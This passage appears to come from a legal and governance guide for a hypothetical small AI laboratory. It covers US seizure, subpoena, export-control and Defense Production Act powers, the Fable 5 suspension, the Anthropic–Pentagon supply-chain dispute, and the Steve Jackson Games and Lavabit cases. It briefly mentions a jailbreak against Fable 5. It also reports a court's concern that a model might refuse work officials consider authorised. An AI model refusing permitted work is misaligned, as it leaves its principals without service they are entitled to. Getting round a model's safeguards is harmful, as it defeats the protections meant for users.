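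If someone posts a recipe in the chat, the staff can delete the message and record who saw it, but those people will still know it. If ten of the twelve staff know the technique, the laboratory should stop treating it as a compartment secret and let all ten check the work that uses it.

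## What governments can lawfully seize, compel or forbid

Output caps and compartments offer no legal defence against a government. The laboratory's rules support an administrator who refuses to give a colleague the weights, but refusing a court order may lead to jail for contempt. The board therefore needs to know which officials can demand what. In the United States, separate laws grant these powers, and an official who has one doesn't automatically have the others.

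| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What the organisation must do | Payment | How it can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrant | Probable cause that a place holds evidence of a crime | A judge | Let officers take or copy what the warrant describes | None | Usually afterwards, by asking a court to return the property |
| Subpoena | An investigation or lawsuit that needs records or testimony | A prosecutor, agency or court | Hand over the records or testify | Little or none | Ask for narrower terms before the deadline |
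| Defense Production Act order | A need of national defence, broadly defined | The president, or a department acting for him | Fill the government's order before other customers' orders | The contract price | Reject it on the grounds that the rules allow, or sue |
| Patent secrecy order | A patent application that could harm national security if it became public | The patent office, on a defence agency's advice | Keep the invention secret | Possible, on application | Appeal to the commerce secretary |
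| Export control | A transfer abroad, or to a foreigner at home | The Commerce Department | Get a licence or stop | None | Apply for a licence, appeal within the department, or sue on narrow grounds |
| Emergency economic powers | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | The president, usually through the Treasury | Stop the listed dealings and freeze the listed property | None | Ask for a licence, or sue |
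| Taking of property | A public use that Congress has authorised | The agency that Congress has empowered | Give up the property | Market value | Dispute the authority or the price in court |

### Warrants, subpoenas and the cloud provider

Officers can search the laboratory even if it isn't suspected of a crime. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a police search of a student newspaper for photographs of other people's crimes. If a rival accuses the laboratory's newest engineer of bringing stolen code with him, officers could get a warrant for the office even if they think everyone else there is innocent. Federal rules let them seize whole disks and search them later. Congress responded to *Zurcher* by giving extra protection to people preparing material for publication, and the games publisher Steve Jackson Games later used that protection to win damages from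 the Secret Service.

A laboratory that receives a subpoena searches its own records, which gives its lawyer time to negotiate. Neither a company nor, under *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the employee who keeps its records can withhold them on grounds of self-incrimination. Regulators can make similar demands. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several leading AI companies, and the law firm Baker Botts expects the agency to compel executives to testify and produce documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

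Investigators can also go to the cloud provider. American providers have to produce customer data they control even when the servers are abroad, and a judge can forbid them to warn the customer. The government could therefore obtain a copy of the weights without anyone at the laboratory finding out. If the laboratory alone holds the encryption keys, investigators have to ask it for them, as they asked the email company Lavabit in 2013.

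The law is less clear on when a court can make a company create something new. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple objected, the FBI found another way in, and the government dropped the case before any higher court ruled.

### Orders for national defence

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put government contracts ahead of their other work. According to the Associated Press, presidents have used it to obtain medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, baby formula in 2022, and food and housing for Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria. Wilfully refusing a valid order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

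Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press that nobody had ever used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. A company can object that it doesn't already make the product or that the terms are unreasonable, though the government may try to overrule the objection.

Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, its rules also let a supplier reject an order for something that it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. An unreleased research model seems to qualify, but the hypothetical laboratory would lose much of this protection once it started selling access.

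Officials can also use the Act to demand information. In 2023 President Biden used it to order AI companies to share safety test results, but President Trump later revoked the order. The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, so a lawyer whose client receives an order under it should first check that the Act is still in force.

### Secrecy orders on patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the applicant to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year in peacetime, but the office can renew it repeatedly. An applicant who publishes anyway risks prison and loses the right to a patent.

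For privately funded work, the process starts with a patent application, so a laboratory that never tries to patent a training technique gives the patent office nothing to examine. The laboratory also gives up the right to stop others from using the technique, but this matters little to a group that would rather publish its methods or keep them secret.

### Export controls and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

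On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny every foreign national access to two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models that day for all its customers, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no other way to be sure of complying.

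The suspension lasted about 18 days. Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Republic World, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*).

Anthropic complained that the letter did not detail the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round the model's safeguards, but said the demonstration revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. S&P Global reported that the department's export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told lawmakers the decision followed an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House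 beforehand. The department didn't publish the evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's account is fair.

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the legal basis is the department's power to send one company a confidential "is informed" letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting a particular item. Export includes the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States. The essay argues that customers who type questions and read the answers never see the weights or the code, so nobody has released the technology to them. The department could reply that customers can use the answers to train an imitation. However, its own rules don't count sharing a compiled program as such a release, even though a determined engineer can often reconstruct the source code from it.

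This argument is good for Anthropic's customers but much weaker for the laboratory's staff. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving someone direct access to weights is probably a release, and the laboratory's researchers work much more directly with the weights than customers do. Suppose four of the twelve are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. An order that lasted as long as the Fable one would bar each of them from using the model for about 12 working days, and if one of them ran the training machines, everyone else's work might stop too.

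The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. The laboratory can keep a confidential list of staff who would need a licence, but shouldn't use it to decide whom to hire.

A company has few ways to challenge an export order, because Congress exempted these decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging agencies. A lawsuit generally has to claim that the department exceeded its statute or violated the Constitution. Publishing early gives some protection, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available, but publication can't be undone.

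The emergency economic powers are mainly a risk for organisations with foreign owners, investors or customers. Once the president has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, the Treasury can block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The owner keeps the title but can't use or sell the property. A laboratory whose main investor appears on a sanctions list could suddenly lose access to its funding. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the law granting these powers, unlike the export rules, bars controls on "informational materials", and that the Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services.

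### *Youngstown* and compensation

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills before a strike could close them. No statute authorised this, and in 1947 Congress had considered allowing such seizures and decided against it. In *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to act must come from Congress or the Constitution, and that Truman's order had support from neither.

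Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress was silent, and weakest when Congress had opposed it. A president who sent soldiers to seize the laboratory's disks without a statute authorising it would face the same legal objection as Truman.

*Youngstown* does not prevent seizures that Congress has authorised, and it does not apply to ordinary search warrants. The Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. A conscription statute still lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces, although a model trained on somebody else's computers is very different from the factories Congress had in mind. Congress could also pass a new law authorising seizures of AI.

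A victory in court might come too late as well. The steel companies won within eight weeks, which is very fast for a constitutional case, and they got working mills back. An AI laboratory that won as quickly would get its disks back, but it couldn't check whether officials had kept a copy of the weights.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under this rule. A separate federal law lets the government use a patented invention or copyrighted code without permission, and the owner can claim money but can't stop the use. Courts normally award market value. The laboratory spent about $1 million on its training run, but a court might value the unreleased model at much less or much more. If the laboratory's purpose was to keep the model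 away from careless users, a payment wouldn't undo the loss.

### The Anthropic dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The bans were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

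On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems, and would stop it from working with defence contractors and other agencies. Hegseth warned that the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

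Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused two days later. By then the Pentagon seemed to be dropping the second threat, since its spokesman mentioned only the designation and the end of the partnership, as the Associated Press reported.

On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered the designation and told defence contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic under two procurement laws. The Pentagon also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, challenging one designation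 in each.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it a fair hearing beforehand and broken the procurement law. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left "trust" as its only reason for singling out Anthropic. Lin also thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act undermined the government's case, because it implied that the company was essential to national security.

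The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled differently on the designation made under the other law. In April it refused to suspend that designation while the case continued, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during a military conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that officials considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. It was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply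 Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

This reasoning should worry any safety laboratory that hopes to sell to the military. Nearly every developer trains its models to refuse some requests and could change them in an update. If those facts are enough to justify the label, officials could apply it to almost any supplier they disagree with.

The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and ban it from contractors' defence work, but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing,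 because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force unless a court overturns it or the Pentagon withdraws it.

The government threatened to compel Anthropic's services, but instead it stopped buying from the company and ordered others to stop too. It did not seize Claude's weights or issue an order under the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the government can use that Act to make a company supply an AI model without its safeguards, or retrain one so that it stops refusing.

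### The secret review of new models

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Fable letter, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as a plan to work with industry on AI security. The order set up a voluntary system for officials to examine the most advanced models before companies release them, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finished the rules in August but did not publish them.

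The rules were still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could read the rules, or whether participating companies could still share their models with other governments. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, wrote that open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview that large companies received.

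Conner's description seems fair. A developer can decline a voluntary review, but the Fable episode showed that the Commerce Department can restrict a model by letter, with effect the same day. The developer has to guess whether declining makes such a letter more likely, and a small laboratory has fewer contacts to ask.

The government also has few people to do the testing. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the responsible centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. A small, politically supervised centre probably wouldn't spend much time on a twelve-person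 laboratory, but if it did take an interest, the laboratory couldn't look up the standard it had to meet.

A separate arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does not bind the laboratory, which did not sign it. Trump and six large technology companies signed the accord on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies later agreed to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim to hold the first committee meetings by 31 January 2027. Baker Botts points out that the accord has no formal means of enforcement.

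### Britain and China

British judges can't strike down an Act of Parliament. In 1964 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held in *Burmah Oil v Lord Advocate* that the Crown owed compensation for oil installations that British forces had destroyed in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese. Parliament cancelled the claim the next year with a retroactive law. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations to requisition or confiscate property "with or without compensation", but Parliament has to approve the regulations within days.

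Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 also lets ministers review, block or undo the sale of a company or its assets on security grounds, even in ordinary times. Those assets can include ideas and techniques, so a small laboratory could need the government's consent to sell a training method, even one it had never written down.

In China, the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The state can also requisition civilian property for defence, with compensation. A company can complain to officials, but Chinese courts cannot invalidate a national law and are not independent of the Communist Party. A Chinese laboratory would therefore have little hope of a ruling like *Youngstown*, in which the US Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of steel mills.

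### Public ownership and looser forms of control

Under full nationalisation, a government owns a company and can choose who runs it. A government can get much of the same control through contracts, licences and orders, while private shareholders still own the company and bear its financial risk. It can also buy part of a company, as when the United States agreed in August 2025 to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel.

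Charles Jennings, a former head of an AI company, argued for full nationalisation in *Politico* in 2023. He thought the government should take over the development of the most powerful systems because companies racing for profit could not be trusted to restrain themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that no start-up could handle superintelligence, because it could neither keep out foreign spies nor provide a legitimate chain of command for something with such military importance. He expected the government to take charge but thought it might leave the companies in private hands, much as it does with weapons manufacturers.

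In 2024, Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal of Vanderbilt University proposed a less drastic kind of public ownership, in which the government would build its own AI systems so that it would not depend on a few contractors. The government would not take over existing companies, but it would compete with them for engineers.

Opponents of a government AI project worry about how much power it would hold. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued that several competing projects can check one another, while a single one could give a small group enormous power. They also doubted that merging the projects would slow the race with China. The Trump administration objects on economic grounds. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the president credits the country's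 lead in AI to the talent and innovation of its industry, and promises not to stifle it with burdensome rules.

The concern that public ownership would concentrate power seems stronger than the argument for public ownership, at least until a law limits what the government may do with models it owns. Supporters can cite the Anthropic dispute, in which a private company refused uses that an elected government considered lawful. But Judge Lin found that the same government had punished the company for its opinions, and under public ownership those officials could have removed Claude's restrictions themselves.

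Anthropic has supported a middle position. In its statement on the Fable order, it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it follows a transparent and fair process set by statute. This would be a form of licensing and would not change ownership.

Nationalising a twelve-person laboratory would achieve rather little. The government would own the weights and code, but it could not make the researchers stay, and if they left, much of the laboratory's knowledge would go with them. The government could get most of the same benefit by offering the researchers jobs.

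### What could plausibly reach twelve people

The laboratory is most likely to face a subpoena or a search warrant. Either could arise from a matter unrelated to AI, such as an accusation against a new employee, a tax dispute or a customer's crime.

An export order is less likely but would do more damage. Officials would need to believe that the model was dangerous in foreign hands, which is hard to argue if anyone can download an equally good one. The risk rises sharply if the model becomes unusually good at a task such as breaking into computers. The laboratory would also have much less time than Anthropic's lawyers to work out how to comply.

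A supply-chain designation mainly threatens organisations that sell to the government or its contractors, but Hegseth's first directive went much further. A similar one could hurt the laboratory even if it had sold nothing to the Pentagon, because its cloud provider may well be a defence contractor. If the government told contractors to stop all business with the laboratory, the provider might close its account at once instead of waiting for a court. Judge Lin found this kind of ban unlawful, but her final ruling came six months after the announcement. At $200,000 per person a year, six months of salaries would cost the laboratory $1.2 million.

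An order under the Defense Production Act is unlikely while the model is unreleased and unremarkable. A patent secrecy order is avoidable, and emergency economic powers matter little if the organisation has no foreign owners or customers. Outright seizure is the least likely, because the government would need a law authorising it and a reason to want this model when it could buy a better one.

An official may telephone the founder, mention national security and ask for a copy of the weights without using any of these powers. The founder can refuse if there is no legal order behind the request, but she has to know to ask whether there is one.

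## Preparing for a seizure or a government order

If the founder asks officials for a legal order, they may come back with one. Two small American companies had no plan for such an order. In 1990 the Secret Service searched a games publisher and took its unfinished book. In 2013 a court ordered an email provider to hand over its encryption keys, and the owner closed the business.

### Steve Jackson Games

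Steve Jackson Games, in Austin, Texas, published game books and ran an electronic bulletin board called Illuminati, where 365 people exchanged messages. One of its employees, Loyd Blankenship, ran a different bulletin board from his home, where he had posted a document about the 911 emergency telephone system. Someone had taken the document from the phone company Bell South. The Secret Service thought Blankenship might have another copy at work, where he could also delete files. Nobody ever had grounds to suspect the company itself, according to *Judge's Decision in SJ Games vs. Secret Service*, from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas.

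On 1 March 1990 Secret Service agents took three computers and more than 300 disks from the office of Steve Jackson Games. They also took the draft and backup copies of *GURPS Cyberpunk*, a book the company had meant to publish within weeks. Steve Jackson went to the Secret Service with a lawyer the next day, but the agents let him copy only a few files. The company's *SJ Games vs. the Secret Service* describes how they kept promising his lawyer complete copies "tomorrow". The Secret Service returned most of the equipment on 21 June. The agent in charge later admitted that the agency could have copied and returned everything within eight days.

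The company, already short of cash, dismissed eight people. That was nearly half its staff, according to EFF, a digital rights group that formed that summer and financed Jackson's lawsuit. The current backups were no help because they were in the same office as the originals, so the remaining staff rebuilt the book from old backups, notes, memory and copies used to test the game.

The Privacy Protection Act, which Congress passed after *Zurcher* to protect unpublished work, should have helped Steve Jackson Games. During the search an employee told an agent that the company was a publisher, but the agent had never heard of the Act. The prosecutor would have stopped the search if anybody had called him. Even Jackson's lawyers apparently didn't think of the Act for months.

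In March 1993 Judge Sam Sparks ruled that the Secret Service had broken the Act from 2 March onwards. He found no violation on the day of the search, because the agents did not yet have reason to believe they were seizing a publisher's work. The company's claim therefore depended on somebody telling the agents what they had taken. Sparks awarded the company $51,040 for expenses and lost profit, and it also recovered more than $250,000 in legal fees.

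The money came three years late, and it couldn't undo the harm to Illuminati's users. Sparks found that agents had read their private email and deleted some of it.

Incorporating his business did not protect Jackson from the search. Keeping work on separate machines helped a little, because the agents took only the computers that held *Cyberpunk* files, according to the company.

### Lavabit

Ladar Levison owned and ran Lavabit, an email company with more than 400,000 users. On 28 June 2013 a judge authorised the FBI to attach a device to Lavabit's network to record who was exchanging messages with one customer, and when, but not the content of the messages. The court kept the customer's name secret, though Edward Snowden was reportedly one of Lavabit's users.

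Lavabit encrypted its paying customers' stored mail so that, in theory, only the customer could read it. It separately encrypted mail travelling to and from the company. Judge Agee (2014) explained in *In re: Under Seal* that Lavabit used only five pairs of keys for this second kind of encryption, partly to save money, so giving up one of them could expose every customer. Lavabit's owner, Levison, agreed to the FBI's monitoring device but refused to hand over the keys, and without them the FBI couldn't pick out the data of the customer it was investigating.

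On 13 July Levison offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it at the end of the order's 60 days. Prosecutors refused because they wanted the data immediately and could not check his work. A judge issued a warrant for the keys on 16 July and, on 1 August, gave him until 5 p.m. the next day to comply. Levison gave the FBI 11 pages of largely illegible characters in 4-point type. The judge then imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day. Two days later Levison surrendered usable keys and shut Lavabit down.

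In *Secrets, lies and Snowden's email*, Levison (2014) recalled needing a week to find a suitable lawyer. The case was secret, so he could tell only lawyers that he was looking for one. He attended his first hearing alone, more than 1,000 miles from home, and objected in a single sentence to surrendering the keys. His lawyers later challenged the warrant but not the original order.

The appeals court upheld the sanctions in April 2014, mainly because Lavabit had not raised its arguments in time. Levison complained that the judge had held him in contempt without a hearing. He had a point about the penalty, but he had already had two hearings at which he could have challenged the original order. Just Security notes that the court never decided whether the surveillance law entitled the government to the keys, so Levison may have had a good argument that no appeals judge considered.

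Lavabit was a limited liability company, a form that normally protects an owner's personal property from business debts. It did not protect Lavabit's owner, Levison, from contempt of court, and the courts treated him and the company as one. As sole owner, he could close the business on his own authority. Schneier's *Lavabit E-Mail Service Shut Down* contrasts this with a public corporation, which belongs to its shareholders. But the FBI already had the keys when Levison closed Lavabit.

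Backups would not have helped Lavabit, because the government wanted access and Lavabit had not lost any files. Separate keys for each customer might have helped, by letting Lavabit obey the order without exposing its other customers.

### Seven preparations

The laboratory should first sign an agreement with a lawyer who handles federal searches, and find another who knows export law. A company generally can't represent itself in federal court, and Judge Agee doubted that Lavabit, an email provider, should have represented itself. Both lawyers should spend a couple of hours learning where the weights, keys and client records are. A rough guess for the initial budget is $10,000.

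The lawyer can also write a one-page notice listing the drafts the laboratory intends to publish. The Privacy Protection Act may not cover AI research papers, and it gives much less protection to people who are themselves suspects. If it does apply, agents who have received the notice will find it hard to claim they didn't know the drafts were meant for publication. Staff should also ask the agents for the prosecutor's name so that the lawyer can phone the prosecutor during the search.

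The laboratory should decide who meets officials who arrive with a warrant. The office manager is a sensible choice, with two deputies to cover holidays. This person copies the warrant, phones the lawyer, accompanies the agents and writes down what they take. Nobody should block the search, lie, or offer access that the warrant doesn't require. Staff may decline to answer questions until they have spoken to a lawyer, but the laboratory must not order them to stay silent, because that could be obstruction.

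The third preparation is a page of instructions for checking and contesting an order. Staff should note who issued it, what it covers, when it is due and whom they may tell about it. They should confirm it by calling the court or agency on a number they have looked up, since criminals sometimes impersonate police. The lawyer should then object to each order separately, put every legal ground in writing, and ask the judge to suspend the order during the dispute. Lavabit lost its appeal largely because it had not objected in this way.

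Fourth, the laboratory should keep client records, staff members' personal files and letters to lawyers apart from the research, with different keys for each. The agents in Austin set out to take the information on any computer Blankenship could use. If an engineer who comes under suspicion can reach only a few systems, the laboratory's lawyer can ask for a narrower search on that basis, though a judge may still let agents take more.

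Fifth, somebody outside the office should hold a backup. A university department in another city, for example, could keep an encrypted copy of the weights, code, contracts and payroll records. The custodian also needs spare security keys and recovery codes, stored apart from the encrypted copy, because agents who take the staff's laptops may also take their physical login keys. The backup is meant to keep the laboratory running. It can't keep the files from the government, because agents can serve a warrant on the custodian too.

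Sixth, the laboratory needs an account with a second cloud provider, and it should try running the model there before it has to. Using four GPUs for a weekend costs about $480. A second provider is useful if the first one panics and closes the account, but an order that binds every American provider would stop both from serving the laboratory.

An order may also bar only some of the staff from the model, as the Fable order did. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argued for options short of a complete shutdown. The laboratory can prepare for a partial shutdown by making sure it can suspend each person's access separately and that two people who would not need a licence know how to operate the training machines.

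Finally, the board should name three people, in order, who would run the laboratory if the directors were unreachable or had a conflict of interest. The acting leader could pay staff, instruct lawyers and comply with orders, but could not sell or publish the weights. They would also need savings to draw on. Jackson waited almost four months to get back most of his equipment, and four months of salaries would cost the laboratory $800,000. If it can't save that much, half would give it time to find a loan.

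### Hiding, deleting and sending work abroad

All of these preparations are meant for a time when no investigation is expected. Once the laboratory receives legal process, or has reason to expect it, hiding or destroying relevant material can be a crime. Under US law, destroying or concealing records to obstruct a federal investigation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and this can apply before the investigation begins.

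The laboratory therefore has to stop routine deletion as soon as it expects an investigation. It normally deletes old checkpoints after their 90-day lock expires, and someone following that schedule could destroy evidence by accident. Its lawyer should be able to stop all deletion with one phone call to either administrator. A program that erased the weights whenever agents entered the office would be far worse than an accidental deletion, because the laboratory would have built it to defeat a seizure.

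Sending weights or unpublished techniques abroad can require an export licence, even if the recipient is a branch of the same organisation or only stores a backup. Encrypting them may not remove the need for a licence, because giving somebody abroad the key may count as giving them the contents. If the laboratory wants a foreign custodian, it should get written advice and any licence it needs before it sends anything. A backup sent after a dispute has started would also look like an attempt to evade a court, even if it was innocent.

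### What legal form can do

None of the usual legal forms exempts the laboratory from a warrant, but some prevent a single frightened or greedy person from giving the work away.

| Legal form | How it helps | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | No shareholders can sell the organisation, and its assets have to serve its stated purpose | Courts can issue the same orders, and state officials gain the power to supervise it as a charity |
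| Trustees with fixed duties | The founder can truthfully say that she has no authority to hand over the weights | A court can order the trustees to hand them over, or replace them |
| Several legal entities | A lawsuit or debt against one may not reach property that another owns | Officials can serve all of them, and a court may look at who really controls the files |

Trustees would be the most useful of these measures when an official phones without an order. The trust document could require two trustees to see a written order and take legal advice before releasing anything. Splitting twelve people among several companies seems less worthwhile. Each company needs its own accounts and contracts, and a judge may give the separation little weight if the same founder runs them all.

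The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a much more ambitious proposal for companies that develop AGI in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He suggests that such a company sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide, with a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. It could put some of its intellectual property in overseas holding companies, and distribute data centres and copies of the weights among several countries. He also mentions giving foreign states digital keys that would let enough of them, acting together, halt the company's data centres.

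Bostrom hopes this would make a seizure unpopular and unrewarding. Influential people at home would own shares and would lose money if the company were seized. Rival states would receive part of the profits, so they would have less reason to race against the company or sabotage it. A government that knew it couldn't capture the overseas assets might not attempt a seizure. He also thinks the arrangement would be fairer than American nationalisation, which would leave 95.8% of the world's people without a stake.

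He admits that the host government would keep a great deal of power, including the power to forbid a product, halt the development of new models, invoke the Defense Production Act, or block foreigners from buying large stakes. He wants political leaders to promise not to nationalise the company, preferably in laws and treaties, but a later government could break those promises. He also thinks AGI companies may be easier targets than arms manufacturers because they employ fewer people and voters may blame them for lost jobs.

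Copies of the weights stored abroad let the owners carry on working after a seizure, but they don't keep the model out of the government's hands, because it needs only one copy to run the model and can take the one at home. An off switch controlled by foreign states could also provoke the intervention it is meant to deter. In the Anthropic dispute, the appeals court accepted the Pentagon's concern about a supplier that could in theory alter its own model, and officials would presumably be much more worried if foreign states could switch a model off.

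The proposal offers the invented laboratory very little, because the laboratory's collapse would not cost any senator or foreign minister a noticeable amount of money. A foreign investor would also expose the laboratory to security reviews and emergency economic powers that it can otherwise mostly ignore.

### Accepting government protection

An organisation's legal form does not protect it from a foreign intelligence service, which copies files without seeking a court order. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that some measures against the most capable states might need government support and years of preparation. A laboratory that accepts this support gives officials knowledge of its work and some influence over it.

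The case for state protection is largely economic. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued on 30 November that Washington must treat the security of leading AI laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than a business decision for the laboratories. The think tank IFP explains that companies would otherwise spend too little on security because, for example, a backdoor that a foreign state plants in a model for use in a future war doesn't reduce the developer's profits in peacetime.

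Governments can offer help that a small laboratory can't easily buy. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* mentions intelligence and long experience in cybersecurity. A warning that a particular group is currently attacking AI companies could help a twelve-person laboratory more than another piece of security software.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht gives reasons for keeping some distance from the government. He accepts that the security risks are real and expects the state to take more control of advanced AI whether or not people want it to. But he warns that blindly trusting this process could concentrate power dangerously and put the technology in the hands of intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees. He wants security measures that also distribute some of that power.

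Current American arrangements justify some of his caution. Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. By its own terms, the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. But the agency also breaks into foreign computer systems, so the people best able to find a laboratory's weaknesses also know how to exploit them. Before signing, a laboratory that wants the UK AI Security Institute to test its model should also ask whether the unpublished rules allow this.

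How much officials learn about the laboratory depends on the kind of help the government gives. The laboratory can receive warnings about attackers while revealing almost nothing. If the government vets its staff, officials learn who can reach the weights and a lot about those people's private lives. Government testers who break into the system learn how its defences are laid out. If the laboratory moves the model into a government building, officials have physical custody of it.

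The laboratory's present model needs only level 3 protection, so the laboratory can accept the warnings and hire private testers. If it agrees to more government involvement, a written agreement should name the agency, forbid copies of the weights, limit who may read the test results and set an end date. The agreement can't prevent a later warrant, and officials will still remember what they learned.

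If a model needs level 4, the laboratory is probably better off accepting its government's help than keeping the model in an office that foreign spies can enter at will, at least in a country with independent courts. The laboratory can sue its own government, as Anthropic did, but it has no practical way to make a foreign agency delete a stolen file. It should decide whether to accept help before training the model, while it can still choose not to build it.

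### A morning's rehearsal

The laboratory can test its plan with a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an invented emergency as somebody announces each new development. Its lawyer should run the exercise, partly because this may help keep the notes confidential. All twelve staff and at least two directors take part. The founder stays silent from 9:30, because in the scenario she is on a plane.

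| Time | What the lawyer announces | Result that would show the laboratory is unprepared |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A caller mentions national security and asks the founder for the weights by noon | She agrees to help before asking for a written order, or nobody checks who he is |
| 9:30 | Agents arrive with a warrant for every computer the newest engineer can use | Staff take more than 15 minutes to reach a lawyer, or nobody knows which systems he can use |
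| 10:15 | The agents take the laptops, the security keys and the backup in the office | Nobody can log in, or only the founder can open the other backup |
| 11:00 | The cloud provider will close the laboratory's account at 5 p.m. | The model isn't running at the second provider by then |
| 11:30 | A court demands an encryption key by Friday and forbids staff to discuss the order with outsiders | The same key opens the weights and every client's records, or the draft objection leaves out a legal ground |
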